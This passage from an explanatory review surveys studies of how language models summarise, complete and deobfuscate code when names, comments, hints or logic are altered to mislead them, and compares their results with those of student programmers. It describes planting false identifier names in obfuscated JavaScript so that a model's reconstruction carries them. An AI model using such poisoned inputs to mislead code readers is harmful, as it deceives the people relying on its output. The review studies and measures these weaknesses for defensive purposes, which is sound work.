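| GPT-3.5 | 18.8 | 14.1 | 15.0 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 17.8 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 19.9 | 17.3 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |

Placeholders lowered the average ROUGE-L score by 3.4 points and false names lowered it by 4.9. This small difference may understate how much worse false names are, because ROUGE-L, like BLEU, doesn't distinguish a vague summary from a false one.

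A multiple-choice test separates the two better. The models saw each function with two descriptions, its own and that of the function which had supplied the false names, and had to pick the right one. This is the percentage of correct choices:

| Model | Original | Placeholders | False names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
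| GPT-4o mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

Three of the four models did almost exactly as well with placeholders as before, so the rest of the code held enough information for this choice. The same three lost between 20 and 25 points with false names, and GPT-3.5 did barely better than a coin toss. The false names outweighed evidence that the models could use when the names were placeholders. Missing information therefore can't explain this drop, though it may explain much of the damage from erased names.

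The false names also shifted the summaries toward the function the names came from. On average, a summary resembled that function's comment more than a random comment, though it resembled the correct comment most.

Shen and colleagues also had models finish incomplete functions, and one case shows how far a name can pull a model. The original function, `mean_absolute_deviation`, calculates how far a set of numbers lies from its average. After the renaming, GPT-3.5 received this beginning:

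```python
def even_odd_count(num):
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

The model continued the function with code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference, although dividing a sum by a length does not count even numbers. It completed the function correctly when given the original names or placeholders.

False names do little harm when a line or two of code gives the answer. Shen and colleagues asked three models what type of value a variable held, such as a number or a list, in 317 cases where the nearby code made this clear. A name that suggested the wrong type changed accuracy by at most about three points, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose. However, only one name in each program was false, and a summary usually depends on many lines.

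### Two programs with planted names

These models all date from 2024 or earlier. In the case study mentioned earlier, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Luis Guzmán Lorenzo tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.6, in March and April 2026. The model had to turn obfuscated JavaScript back into readable code. It also added comments, so the names in its code can be compared with what its comments say the code does.

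The first program draws a network of points joined by lines. It makes the points repel one another, treats the lines as springs, and damps, or slows, all movement at each step so that the drawing settles. Guzmán Lorenzo renamed `repulsion` to `attraction` and `damping` to `amplification`. The second program uses A\*, a standard method for finding a short route across a grid. Guzmán Lorenzo renamed `heuristic`, an estimate of the remaining distance, to `penalty` and `neighbors` to `ancestors`, and swapped the names of the sets of squares already examined and still to be examined.

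An obfuscation program then scrambled the order of the code and moved pieces of text, including the names of settings such as `attraction`, into an encoded table. A model that decodes the table recovers the planted names with the rest of the text.

Opus corrected the false names in every test on unobfuscated code. It detected a misnamed force from a plus or minus sign, and two swapped variable names from the contents of some objects. These tests covered only nine names, with one run each.

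After obfuscation, false names appeared in the reconstructed code in all 13 baseline runs, eight on the network program and five on the route-finding program. But a false name had to be recoverable from the obfuscated code. The heaviest obfuscation split long words into pieces, and under it `amplification` survived in none of six runs, while `attraction` survived in all six.

The 13 runs belong to a main series of 192, in which the model had no tools, while the readable-code tests come from an earlier series in which it had them. Tools can't explain the contrast, because the false names also survived obfuscation in the earlier series. But a small follow-up weakens the contrast. Guzmán Lorenzo gave a fresh copy of Opus readable, reconstructed code with false names and correct comments, and asked it to verify each name. It pointed out false names in two of three runs and fully corrected the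 code in none.

### Asking the model to check

A user who suspects the names might simply ask the model to check them. Guzmán Lorenzo tried four requests on the network program, with three runs each:

- deobfuscate the code;
- deobfuscate it and verify the names;
- verify that each name matches the mathematics;
- treat the decoded names as possibly hostile and compare each with the structure of the algorithm.

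The false names `attraction` and `amplification` remained in all 12 runs, even though the model spent longer on the requests for checks (an average of 52.6 seconds) than on the plain request (36.6 seconds).

The model usually understood the program. In 15 of 17 runs, it put a correct description next to a false name, such as the comment "Repulsion force strength" beside `attraction`. A wrong name in a model's output therefore doesn't prove that it misread the code. Someone who read those comments would learn the correct behaviour, but would miss it if they only searched the reconstructed code for the word "attraction", as would anyone who received the code with the comments removed.

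The figure of 15 is less reliable than the others. Guzmán Lorenzo scored these runs alone and by hand, knowing which names were false. The paper says this test applied to only 17 runs, but its tables list more than 17 in which a false name survived.

Shen and colleagues had somewhat more success with warnings. They told their older models that names might be unreliable, showed them examples, or instructed them to replace every name with a placeholder before summarising the code. Several scores on falsely named code improved, but none reached the score on the original code. Their models were asked for a summary, while Opus had to write out a whole program and name everything in it.

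### Asking for a fresh program

A different request worked much better than any instruction to check. Guzmán Lorenzo asked Opus to write a fresh implementation from scratch instead of deobfuscating the code. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each word appeared in the code for the network program:

| Request | `attraction` (false) | `repulsion` (true) | `amplification` (false) | `damping` (true) |
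|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deobfuscate | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Rewrite with correct names | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Write a fresh implementation | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Asking for a fresh program reduced the survival rate of `attraction` from 100% to 20%. It also removed the false names from the route-finding program in all five runs.

The names could have improved because the model ignored the code and wrote a textbook program from memory. To test this, Guzmán Lorenzo checked the new programs for a list of features from the original, including formulas and numbers. All ten programs contained the listed features, such as a repulsion that weakens with the square of the distance. They are therefore unlikely to differ greatly from the original, but the test doesn't show that they behave identically.

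The counts in the middle row may be inaccurate because a program produced them by searching for words inside blocks of code, which can include comments. If Opus renamed a setting to `repulsion` and added a note that its old name was `attraction`, the search could count both words. Similarly, some of the appearances of `damping` in the top row may come from correct comments. As a check, the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 examined 20 responses for false names without seeing the program's results. It agreed with the program on 17, and in the other three it found `attraction` where the search had missed it.

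When Guzmán Lorenzo used `combustion` for `repulsion`, Opus kept it in all five runs. It also kept `invoice` in all five runs as a name for the route-finding program's estimate of distance. This suggests that Opus didn't keep `attraction` just because it sounds like physics. But when every setting in the network program had a name from engineering, such as `inductance`, Opus corrected the names in all five runs.

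Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that the model detects a consistent set of terms from the wrong field and discards them together, whereas a random mixture has no such pattern to detect. That fits these results, but the model only partly corrected terms from finance, leaving `yield` in place of `repulsion` in three runs out of five. With so few runs, the explanation is still a guess.

### Recovering names or correcting them

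It's debatable whether Opus made a mistake at all. To deobfuscate a program is normally to recover what the programmer wrote, and in this experiment the code really did contain `attraction` before obfuscation. The decoded table was the best available evidence of the original names. By the exact-match standard of Queyrut and colleagues, `attraction` is a perfect answer. (They leave to future work the obfuscation programs that draw replacements from a dictionary, where a recovered name may be a real word with no connection to the code.)

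On this reading, the model keeps the original name and corrects it in the comment by stating what the setting really does, much as an editor leaves a misprint in a quotation and adds a note. This also explains why the model uses the right names when it writes a fresh implementation, since it then has no original to reproduce.

The faithful-recovery reading is harder to reconcile with the requests for checks, particularly the one to verify that each name matches the mathematics. A user who asks for that presumably doesn't want `attraction` for a force that pushes. But as summarised in the paper, these requests don't include instructions for handling a name that fails the check. The request to rewrite with correct names does, and `attraction` still appeared in four of five runs. This result is the best evidence against the faithful-recovery reading, but it is also where the word search is least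 reliable. Reading those five outputs by hand would do much to settle the question.

Guzmán Lorenzo considers both readings and claims only that the wording of the task changes the names without altering the parts of the algorithm that were checked. The rest of the design doesn't support a broader claim. One person invented the test programs, ran the experiments, scored them and also runs a website protected by this kind of obfuscation. The 192 runs cover 50 conditions, most with three to six runs each, and all but nine runs used the same model. The raw outputs are public, so others can rescore them.

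The results still suggest an easy precaution for someone who wants to understand an unfamiliar program, which is to ask for a new implementation as well as a reconstruction and compare the names. Guzmán Lorenzo proposed a similar step but did not test it in practice.

### False comments, print statements and hints

The Opus study also tested false comments in readable code, and they had no effect on the model's analysis. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) found large effects with 17 other models. Like Le and colleagues, they asked the models to predict what a program returns.

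The 1,279 questions come from two collections of Python programs. One consists of 800 short functions that a language model wrote, all with the uninformative name `f`. The other 479 questions use solutions to programming problems from LiveCodeBench. An earlier version of the paper, also by Lam and colleagues, describes three ways of adding false text:

- comments at up to eight kinds of place, such as loops and return statements, that plainly contradict the code;
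- print statements containing similar messages;
- a hint, in the form of a comment, that sounds plausible but points to the wrong result.

For the function `smallest`, shown earlier, a false comment might say that the loop never runs. A false hint might say that the function returns the first item, which would be 7 for the list 7, 3, 5. GPT-4o wrote the comments and hints, and the researchers checked that they were false. They also ran every altered program to confirm it still gave the right output.

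The models answered in two ways, either directly or after working through the program step by step. The table gives the average share of each model's original score that it lost:

| Edit | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| False comments | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| False print statements | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| False hints | 19.7% | 6.2% |
| Placeholder names, dead code and rewritten conditions together | 24.6% | 14.6% |

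In the final version of the paper, Lam and colleagues report overall losses of 23.2% for direct answers and 13.8% with step-by-step reasoning. These averages only partly measure the effect of false text, because the formula in the earlier version gives half the weight to the last row.

False text again did more harm than missing names. When the models answered directly, replacing the names with placeholders, with no other edit, lowered their scores by 4.6 percentage points on average, while adding false comments lowered them by 13.5. Part of the gap arises because the 800 functions called `f` had no informative function name to replace.

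Working step by step removed most of the hints' effect, probably because a model that calculates the result itself relies less on a hint about it. False print statements remained the most harmful. A print statement is part of the program, so a model that follows the code line by line has to process it, and Lam and colleagues found that models often used the printed message in their reasoning.

### Telling a model to ignore the comments

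Lam and colleagues also tried the obvious instruction, to ignore the comments and anything else that isn't code. These are the percentages of correct answers on LiveCodeBench for two of the three models they tested:

| Model and method | No false comments | False comments | False comments, told to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 67.8 | 39.7 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 92.1 | 70.2 | 82.1 |
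| GPT-4o, direct | 64.5 | 45.7 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 94.4 | 87.5 | 89.4 |

The instruction had almost no effect on direct answers. When the models could reason first, it recovered about half of DeepSeek-V3's loss and less than a third of GPT-4o's. Deleting the comments with a simple program before showing the code to the model would be more reliable, but would also remove the true ones.

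Hints affected models trained to reason in different ways. With hints, OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, lost 13 points on the 800 short functions and 28 on LiveCodeBench, far more than it lost with ordinary false comments. DeepSeek-R1 lost at most about two points. QwQ-32B lost about one, but it wrote more than 32,000 tokens on four of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions. Lam and colleagues describe one such case in their slides. The model worked out the correct answer, −1, then tried to reconcile it with a hint that the answer was 12. It failed, and its reasoning turned into the word "Hmm" repeated thousands of times.

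### Why false comments had no effect on Opus

One likely reason is the model. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TREAT*, applied the same kinds of edit to newer models, using programs from two websites of coding exercises. The table shows the results for five models with their reasoning switched on:

| Model | Correct on unedited code | Loss from false comments | Loss from false hints |
|---|---|---|---|
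| GPT-5 | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.7% | 2.5% | 7.6% |
| o4-mini | 99.0% | 13.6% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.6% | 27.6% | 8.4% |

The five models did almost equally well on unedited code, but when given false comments, one lost none of its score and another lost more than a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model from the same company as Opus 4.6, lost only 2.5%, so a loss of zero for Opus would not be surprising.

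Guzmán Lorenzo tested false comments on their own in a single run on one program, which would almost certainly not reveal an effect that spoils one answer in forty, whereas the 17 models in CodeCrash each answered more than a thousand questions.

The tasks also differ. When a model predicts an output, one wrong step usually gives a wrong result. Opus had to explain a familiar kind of simulation, had tools available, and could get the general account right even if a comment misled it about a detail. CodeCrash limited direct answers to 200 tokens, which left little room to notice and resolve a contradiction.

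The effect of false comments also depends on the direction of the question. When Lam and colleagues reversed their test, giving the output and asking for an input that would produce it, false comments raised the average score for direct answers by 4.2%. Several inputs can be correct, so a comment that wrongly dismissed part of the program could lead a model to a simple input that happened to work.

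The Opus result also covers only readable code, where the model corrected false names too. Obfuscation programs normally delete comments, so false comments, unlike the false names, wouldn't normally reach the model in obfuscated code. The study therefore doesn't show that Opus resists false comments better than false names.

In none of these experiments did a model summarise code with false comments in it. The nearest evidence comes from earlier work that *Inside Out* (2025) reviews. Macke and Doyle found that incorrect comments could badly impair a model's ability to write tests for a program, while missing comments made little difference. Imani and colleagues found that models summarised code more accurately with the comments removed. Comments can also mislead a model that is writing code. In *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026), Pan, Sun and colleagues gave models comments written for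 a different problem, and the models' success rate fell by 20.8%. A comment generator that reads a function once and answers in a sentence is closer to the direct answers in CodeCrash than to step-by-step reasoning, so it could well repeat an outdated comment already in the code.

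## Changing what code does and checking whether the summary changes

The experiments so far mostly changed a program's text without changing its behaviour, then checked whether the summary got worse. A model could pass every such test by ignoring the code. If it answered each request with "This function processes its input and returns a result", renaming or adding dead code would never change its answer, so its relative degradation would always be zero.

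A reliable comment generator therefore has to update its description of a program's behaviour when an edit changes that behaviour, and only then. After other edits, the summary's wording may differ, but its description of the behaviour should stay the same.

Rencos, the older model that held up so well under ACCENT, might fail the second requirement. It draws on the comments of similar functions, and changing `<` to `>` leaves a function very similar to the original, so Rencos might well produce the same comment.

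Research on image recognition ran into the same problem earlier. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two ways in which a classifier $f$ can fail. Let $O(x)$ be the label that people give to an image $x$, and let $x^{*}$ be a slightly altered copy:

$$\text{too sensitive: } f(x^{*}) \neq f(x) \text{ but } O(x^{*}) = O(x)$$

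$$\text{too invariant: } f(x^{*}) = f(x) \text{ but } O(x^{*}) \neq O(x)$$

In one example, changing 20 pixels made people read a handwritten 3 as a 5, but classifiers that were too invariant still labelled it 3. One defence came with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test images, no change below a certain size could make the classifier give a wrong label. When Tramèr and colleagues altered images by hand within that limit, the classifier agreed with people only 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

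The guarantee assumed that a small change never alters what an image shows. That assumption would be worse for code, because changing one character can reverse what a function does, while renaming every variable doesn't change what it does.

### Mutating a program

Software testers call a small deliberate change in behaviour a mutation. They put mutations into a correct program to find out whether its tests then fail, as good tests should. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, apply the idea to summaries, with three kinds of mutation:

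| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A line disappears, moves or occurs twice | `j += 1` deleted from a sorting program |
| Value | A number or parameter | `len(arr) > 1` to `len(arr) > 2` |
| Decision | An arithmetic or logical operator | `parent[item] == item` to `parent[item] != item` |

Not every such edit changes the behaviour. In the function `smallest`, shown earlier, changing `<` to `<=` makes no difference for a list of whole numbers, because it only makes the function replace one smallest item with an equal one. Khatib and colleagues wrote their mutations by hand and wanted only edits that changed the behaviour.

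The researchers gave the model each version of a program with the request "Explain the following code snippet in plain English." They used a fresh session for each request so the model could not compare the versions, and reduced random variation in its answers as far as the settings allowed. A person then read the two summaries side by side. The model passed if the reader could identify the change to the code from the differences between the summaries.

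This is one of the functions they used:

```python
def get_min(self):
    if not self.heap:
        return None
    return self.heap[0]
```

This type of heap is a list whose first item is always the smallest. The mutation changes `heap[0]` to `heap[-1]`, which in Python means the last item. For the heap 2, 5, 3, the original returns 2 and the mutated version returns 3. GPT-4 summarised both versions with the same sentence: "This method returns the smallest element in the heap."

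The mutation made the name `get_min` inaccurate, this time by changing the code instead of the name, and the model's summary matched the name.

Other cases involved more than names. After Khatib and colleagues deleted `j += 1` from a merge sort, a standard sorting method, GPT-4 still described the index as increasing, as it does in textbook versions. In another program, they changed a function to print the contents of customers' shopping carts instead of their wallet balances, but left the label "Wallet: " in place. GPT-4 still described the function as printing wallet balances.

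### GPT-4 on programs of increasing complexity

The first experiment used 12 Python programs, which GPT-4 had written with some manual editing, and 27 mutations of each. Two of the researchers independently judged all 324 pairs of summaries and agreed on 96.6% of them.

| Type of program | Mutations identified |
|---|---|
| Single function | 76.5% |
| Single class | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
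| Several classes and threads | 17.3% |

(A multi-threaded program, listed in the last row, runs several sequences of instructions at once.) Overall, the judges could identify 38.9% of the mutations. Neither the kind of mutation nor its position in the program made a statistically significant difference.

The steep fall is hard to interpret. Each row covers only three programs, so one unusual program could change its row's result a lot. The programs also differed in length, with a median of 60 lines when the model passed and 116 when it failed. A summary of a longer program has to leave out more of its lines, so this score would fall with length even if every sentence in every summary were true.

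### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on human-written programs

GPT-4 may find code of its own easier to describe. Khatib and colleagues therefore took 50 programs that people had written for LBPP, a collection of programming problems designed not to overlap with models' training data. They made one mutation of each kind in every program, which gave 150 in all, and tested both GPT-4 and OpenAI's later GPT-5.2:

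| Kind of mutation | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| Decision | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| Value | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-4's score of 49.3% is higher than its overall score in the first experiment. Khatib and colleagues attribute this to the simpler structure of the LBPP programs. But most of these programs are single functions, and GPT-4 scored 76.5% on single functions in the first experiment. It did much worse on comparable human-written code, perhaps because the problems were harder, or because the programs in the first experiment were well-known algorithms in GPT-4's own style.

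GPT-5.2 missed 22 mutations, 12 of them statement mutations. A missing or misplaced line seems harder to spot than a wrong number, which is visible in the code.

Summaries from the newer model, GPT-5.2, also described the code as wrong in more than 48% of the cases the model passed, with words such as "bug" or "will crash". This is more useful than a neutral description, but Khatib and colleagues suggest that the model may be detecting departures from the usual way of writing an algorithm, without reasoning deeply about the code. If so, it might do worse on code that has no usual version, such as a company's own billing rules.

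A summary can also pass without being correct. In many cases, both models mentioned the changed line but described the function as if it still did its intended job. The true share of accurate summaries is therefore probably below 85.3%.

Only one person judged the summaries of the human-written programs. This affects both models' scores alike, so the 36-point improvement is more trustworthy than either score. The study did not test GPT-5.2 on the multi-threaded programs, where GPT-4 did worst. OpenAI has since released newer models.

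The experiment also tests only one of the two requirements. A combined test would show each model three versions of a program: the original, a mutation and a rewrite that behaves like the original. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) describes 332 such sets, built to find out whether models that judge code as correct do so through understanding or by chance.

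### Is it a mistake to leave something out?

A model can fail the mutation test without writing anything false. This function, shown here with one variable renamed, comes from union-find, a method of keeping track of which items belong to the same group:

```python
def find(parent, item):
    if parent[item] == item:
        return item
    return find(parent, parent[item])
```

Every item points to a parent, and the item at the top of each group, the root, points to itself. The function follows these pointers up to the root and returns it.

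Khatib and colleagues mutated the function in two ways. In one, they changed `==` to `!=`. GPT-4 still wrote that the function keeps going if the item is not its own parent, but the mutated function stops in that case.

Khatib and colleagues also changed `return item` to a bare `return`, which made the function always return `None`, Python's value for "nothing", and broke the program that relies on it. GPT-4's summaries of both versions explained that an item is the root if it is its own parent, and neither mentioned the return value. They count this as a failure too, although they accept that both summaries can be accurate and only lack detail. The second summary's accuracy is debatable, because it still described the function as one that "recursively finds the root", which most programmers would take to mean that it returns the root.

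The scores combine these two types of failure, and Khatib and colleagues don't report how many of each there were. GPT-4 failed on 50.7% of the mutations in human-written programs, but the share of summaries that were false could be much smaller. It would be more informative to sort the results by whether the summary describes the new behaviour, leaves it out or describes the old behaviour.

How much an omission matters depends on the reader. Someone who wants to know what `find` is for doesn't need the return value, but someone looking for the bug does. Even detailed descriptions can fail to reveal a bug. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) reports that a reader could recognise 156 of 191 bugs in DeepSeek's code, and 169 of 203 in Claude Opus's, from a description in ordinary language. The remaining bugs, about one in six, depended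 on details of Python. A summary might have to repeat much of the code to reveal every mutation.

### How often summaries of unedited code are wrong

A summary that is false after an edit may also have been false before it, so judging the damage from an edit requires knowing how often the model is wrong about unedited code.

Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, checked by hand 540 comments that three models had written for the same 180 Java methods. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments contained an inaccurate statement, as did a third of GPT-3's and at least half of those by StarCoder, an open model. One GPT-3 comment described a method as raising an error if a certain number isn't positive, but the code returns the special value "not a number" instead.

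Some errors in the summaries couldn't be detected from the code alone. For example, the model wrote that a method for setting a file's compression accepts any option on a certain list, but the programmer's comment allows only four. Kang and colleagues count a statement as an error if it contradicts the programmer's intent in this way. They also chose methods with long human comments, and these methods may be harder to describe than the average method.

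Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024), in *ETF*, found errors in 130 of 411 summaries of unaltered Java methods, or 31.6%. Seven open models, all now outdated, wrote the summaries. The prompt asked for a detailed account, including the method's business purpose, which leaves plenty of room for mistakes. Experts checked 9,933 descriptions of individual items in the code, such as variables and functions, and marked only 303 as incorrect. So a model can describe nearly every item correctly and still make an error in about a third of its summaries.

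One of these methods, `getJobID`, takes the name of a job and only returns −1. The summary described it as connecting to a database and searching for the job's number. Nobody had edited the code to mislead the model. Programmers leave unfinished methods like this in real projects, with names that describe what the methods are meant to do rather than what they do. Maharaj and colleagues attribute 13.2% of the errors to reliance on names and 52.1% to complex code, though they note that the causes overlap.

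At a software engineering conference in July 2026, researchers presented a dataset of original code snippets and altered versions designed to provoke errors of logic. People then marked which AI summaries were false. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, wrote false summaries for 17% of the original snippets and 97% of the altered ones, so most of the second figure can't be due to its ordinary error rate. But the alterations were meant to be difficult, so 97% is not an estimate of how often ordinary edits would lead to false summaries.

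Evidence on newer models comes mainly from conversations. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, analysed the 25 sessions in which Claude wrote a 21,000-line program. Claude's responses were 91.1% accurate when explaining how existing code worked and 79.4% accurate when proposing a change to the design. Between a fifth and a quarter of all responses contained at least one error. The study covered only one project, on an obscure subject, the data formats inside Apple's software. Its error count also includes advice and diagnoses as well as explanations, so it can't be compared with GPT-4's rate to measure progress.

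These rates vary too much by model, summary length and definition of an error for one figure to apply everywhere, so experimenters have to measure the rate for the model and functions they are testing. If 20% of a model's summaries are false before an edit and 30% after it, the edit has caused a net increase of 10 percentage points. Anyone who looked only at the edited code would attribute the full 30% to the edit, which is three times its net effect.

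### Finding the false summaries

Kang and colleagues tried nine existing methods for detecting false comments on GPT-3's output, including BLEU, SBERT similarity and asking GPT-3 whether the comment matched the code. None had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy. A high error rate would matter less if software could pick out the false summaries.

Their own method has a language model write tests from the comment and then runs them on the code. For the comment about the error that never occurs, a test would supply a negative number, check for an error and fail. Accurate comments led to passing tests significantly more often than comments that misdescribed the behaviour. Running code can't check a claim about what the programmer intended, though.

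Maharaj and colleagues instead check each item that the summary mentions. Their software lists these items, looks for each one in the code, and uses a language model to judge whether the summary describes it correctly. With GPT-4o as the checker, this method reached an F1 score of 0.73. When GPT-4o judged the whole summary at once, it scored 0.28, which was no better than chance.

*ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) checks a summary sentence by sentence. It also gives the checker relevant code from elsewhere in the project, which matters because many errors concern things the function only refers to. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with human judgements, compared with about 0.4 for an ordinary request to a language model. Bae and colleagues planted errors in the summaries for this test, so it doesn't show how well the method handles errors that models make on their own.

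The detector presented with the July 2026 dataset did better, with an F1 score of 0.95 on summaries by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. It checks individual items too, then settles doubtful cases using variations that keep the meaning. But the score depends heavily on the mix of code. Where 97% of summaries are false, a detector that flagged every summary would get 0.98.

*Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also uses stability and sensitivity, in this case to detect incorrect explanations of bug fixes. Its program, MetaReJ, makes variants of the faulty code, some with the same bug and some with a different one, and runs the project's tests to confirm which is which. The model explains how to fix each variant, then judges whether each explanation also applies to the original code. It should answer yes for variants with the same bug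 and no for the others. If it gets enough of these wrong, MetaReJ flags the original explanation as incorrect.

On average, 92% of the explanations that MetaReJ flagged were incorrect, and it flagged 64% of all the incorrect ones. The 92% is less impressive given that roughly three quarters of all the explanations were incorrect, as the published scores together imply. Nguyen Tung and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a mistake that a model repeats consistently. GPT-4 made such a mistake when explaining `get_min`, giving the same answer whichever item the function returned.

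## How programmers fare with the same altered code

Programmers rely on names too. Someone reading a function called `smallest` expects it to find the smallest item, and may check the code less carefully. If people make mistakes on the same altered code as models, relying on names isn't a fault unique to models.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, tested 50 undergraduates studying computer science. They took 20 functions of fewer than 15 lines, ten in Python and ten in JavaScript, and prepared five versions of each:

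- the original;
- uninformative names, such as `var_bc5a`;
- misleading names, taken from unrelated code;
- flattened control flow, explained below;
- flattened control flow with uninformative names.

Each student had 75 minutes to answer 12 questions. For each one, they read one version of a function and worked out its output for a given input. They could use pencil and paper but could not run the code or look anything up. No student saw two versions of the same function.

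Even the "original" version lacked an important clue, the function's real name. The researchers had replaced it with `myFunct` in every version except the misleading one, which had a false name.

### Control-flow flattening

A program's control flow is the order in which its statements run. Flattening cuts a function into blocks, places them side by side inside a loop, and uses a variable to decide which block runs next. Here is a flattened version of `smallest`:

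```python
def smallest(items):
    step = 2
    while True:
        if step == 0:
            if items[i] < best:
                best = items[i]
            i += 1
            step = 1
        elif step == 1:
            step = 0 if i < len(items) else 3
        elif step == 2:
            best = items[0]
            i = 0
            step = 1
        elif step == 3:
            return best
```

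For the list 7, 3, 5, the blocks run in the order 2, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 3, and the function returns 3 as before. The names `smallest`, `items` and `best` remain, but a reader has to follow the values of `step` to see that the code goes through a list.

The experiment used a different obfuscation program for each language. The Python one produced numbered blocks. The JavaScript one moved simple operations into functions with meaningless names, so that a comparison such as `x == y` became a call to `VuwWxy['mZikr']`. Some flattened versions also contained hexadecimal numbers, and students gave answers such as "0x0". In these versions, students had to deal with unfamiliar notation as well as unfamiliar structure.

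### What the students got right

The students gave 600 answers, of which 36.5% were correct:

| Version | All answers | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.46% (53 of 131) | 43.3% | 37.5% |
| Uninformative names | 38.68% (41 of 106) | 21.3% | 52.5% |
| Misleading names | 38.02% (46 of 121) | 26.2% | 50.0% |
| Flattened | 34.15% (42 of 123) | 25.8% | 42.6% |
| Flattened, uninformative names | 31.09% (37 of 119) | 15.9% | 48.2% |

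Accuracy fell by about nine points from the first row to the last. Nguyen and colleagues don't report whether the differences between versions are statistically significant. By a standard test for comparing two percentages, a gap this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the two versions were equally hard.

The average also combines opposite results for the two languages. In JavaScript, accuracy fell from 43.3% to 15.9%, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance. In Python, students scored higher on every altered version than on the original. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged students to guess, and that renaming forced them to trace the code. But with so few answers, the rise from 37.5% (24 of 64 correct) to 52.5% (31 of 59) could easily be luck. The study also used different functions and obfuscation programs for each language,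 so the contrast may have little to do with the languages themselves.

Students could score low without misreading the code. One function computes a sequence in which each number is the sum of the three before it, and students had to work out its result for 14, which is 927. Only one of the 12 answers to the original and misleading versions was correct. A student could understand this function well enough to write an accurate comment and still make a mistake in the addition.

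Students took an average of 140 seconds on the originals and about a minute longer on the altered versions. Correct answers tended to be faster than wrong ones in most versions, but they were slower in both languages when the names were misleading. Perhaps the quick students believed the names and the slow ones checked them. But some of the quick wrong answers may have been guesses, and nobody asked the students how sure they were.

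### Does experience protect against false names?

In June 2026, three of the same researchers published *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), which compares these students with language models and also divides the students' answers by experience. The most experienced group scored 40.48% on the original code and 55.56% on the code with misleading names, its best result on any version. The beginners' score fell from 34.21% to 26.32%.

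The 55.56% figure comes from 27 answers, 15 of them correct (4 of 11 in JavaScript and 11 of 16 in Python). Four fewer correct answers would have lowered the score to 40.7%, about the same as on the original code. The "experts" were undergraduates who apparently reported more than a year's experience in the relevant language.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen take the result as a sign that experts rely less on names. An earlier experiment with 88 Java developers, *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, suggests the opposite. The developers found logic errors about 14% faster when the names were more descriptive, but the difference was clear only among the more experienced developers. Experienced programmers may benefit more from good names because they know what such names usually mean, but that knowledge wouldn't protect them from bad names.

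### The same functions given to models

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen gave the 20 functions, in all five versions, to seven models with at most eight billion parameters. Four were reasoning-tuned, or trained to write out their working first. The others were trained to follow instructions or to write code. These are the percentages of correct answers for two reasoning-tuned models (the first two rows), two others and the students:

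| | Original | Uninformative names | Misleading names | Flattened | Flattened, uninformative names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 | 16.8 | 19.8 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 12.4 | 13.2 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 31.1 |

DeepSeek's model lost no points when the names became uninformative but lost 12 when they became misleading. The students lost about two points in both cases. The difference is clearest in JavaScript, where uninformative names roughly halved the students' score but left the model's at 58%. Misleading names lowered the model's score to 38%. So this model could do without informative names, but false ones misled it, as they did the larger models in Shen and colleagues' multiple-choice test.

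Each percentage for a model averages 500 answers, but they are all about the same 20 functions. The researchers asked each question 25 times using 21 different prompts, some of which added distracting code or cut the answer off after 50 tokens. With only the plain request, DeepSeek's score fell from 70% to 55%, a difference of three functions out of 20.

### Are the same functions hard for both?

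Two groups can have the same average score and fail on completely different questions. To find out whether people and models struggled with the same ones, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen calculated Spearman's rank correlation. The method ranks the questions by how often people answered them correctly, ranks them again by how often the model did, and compares the ranks. Without ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

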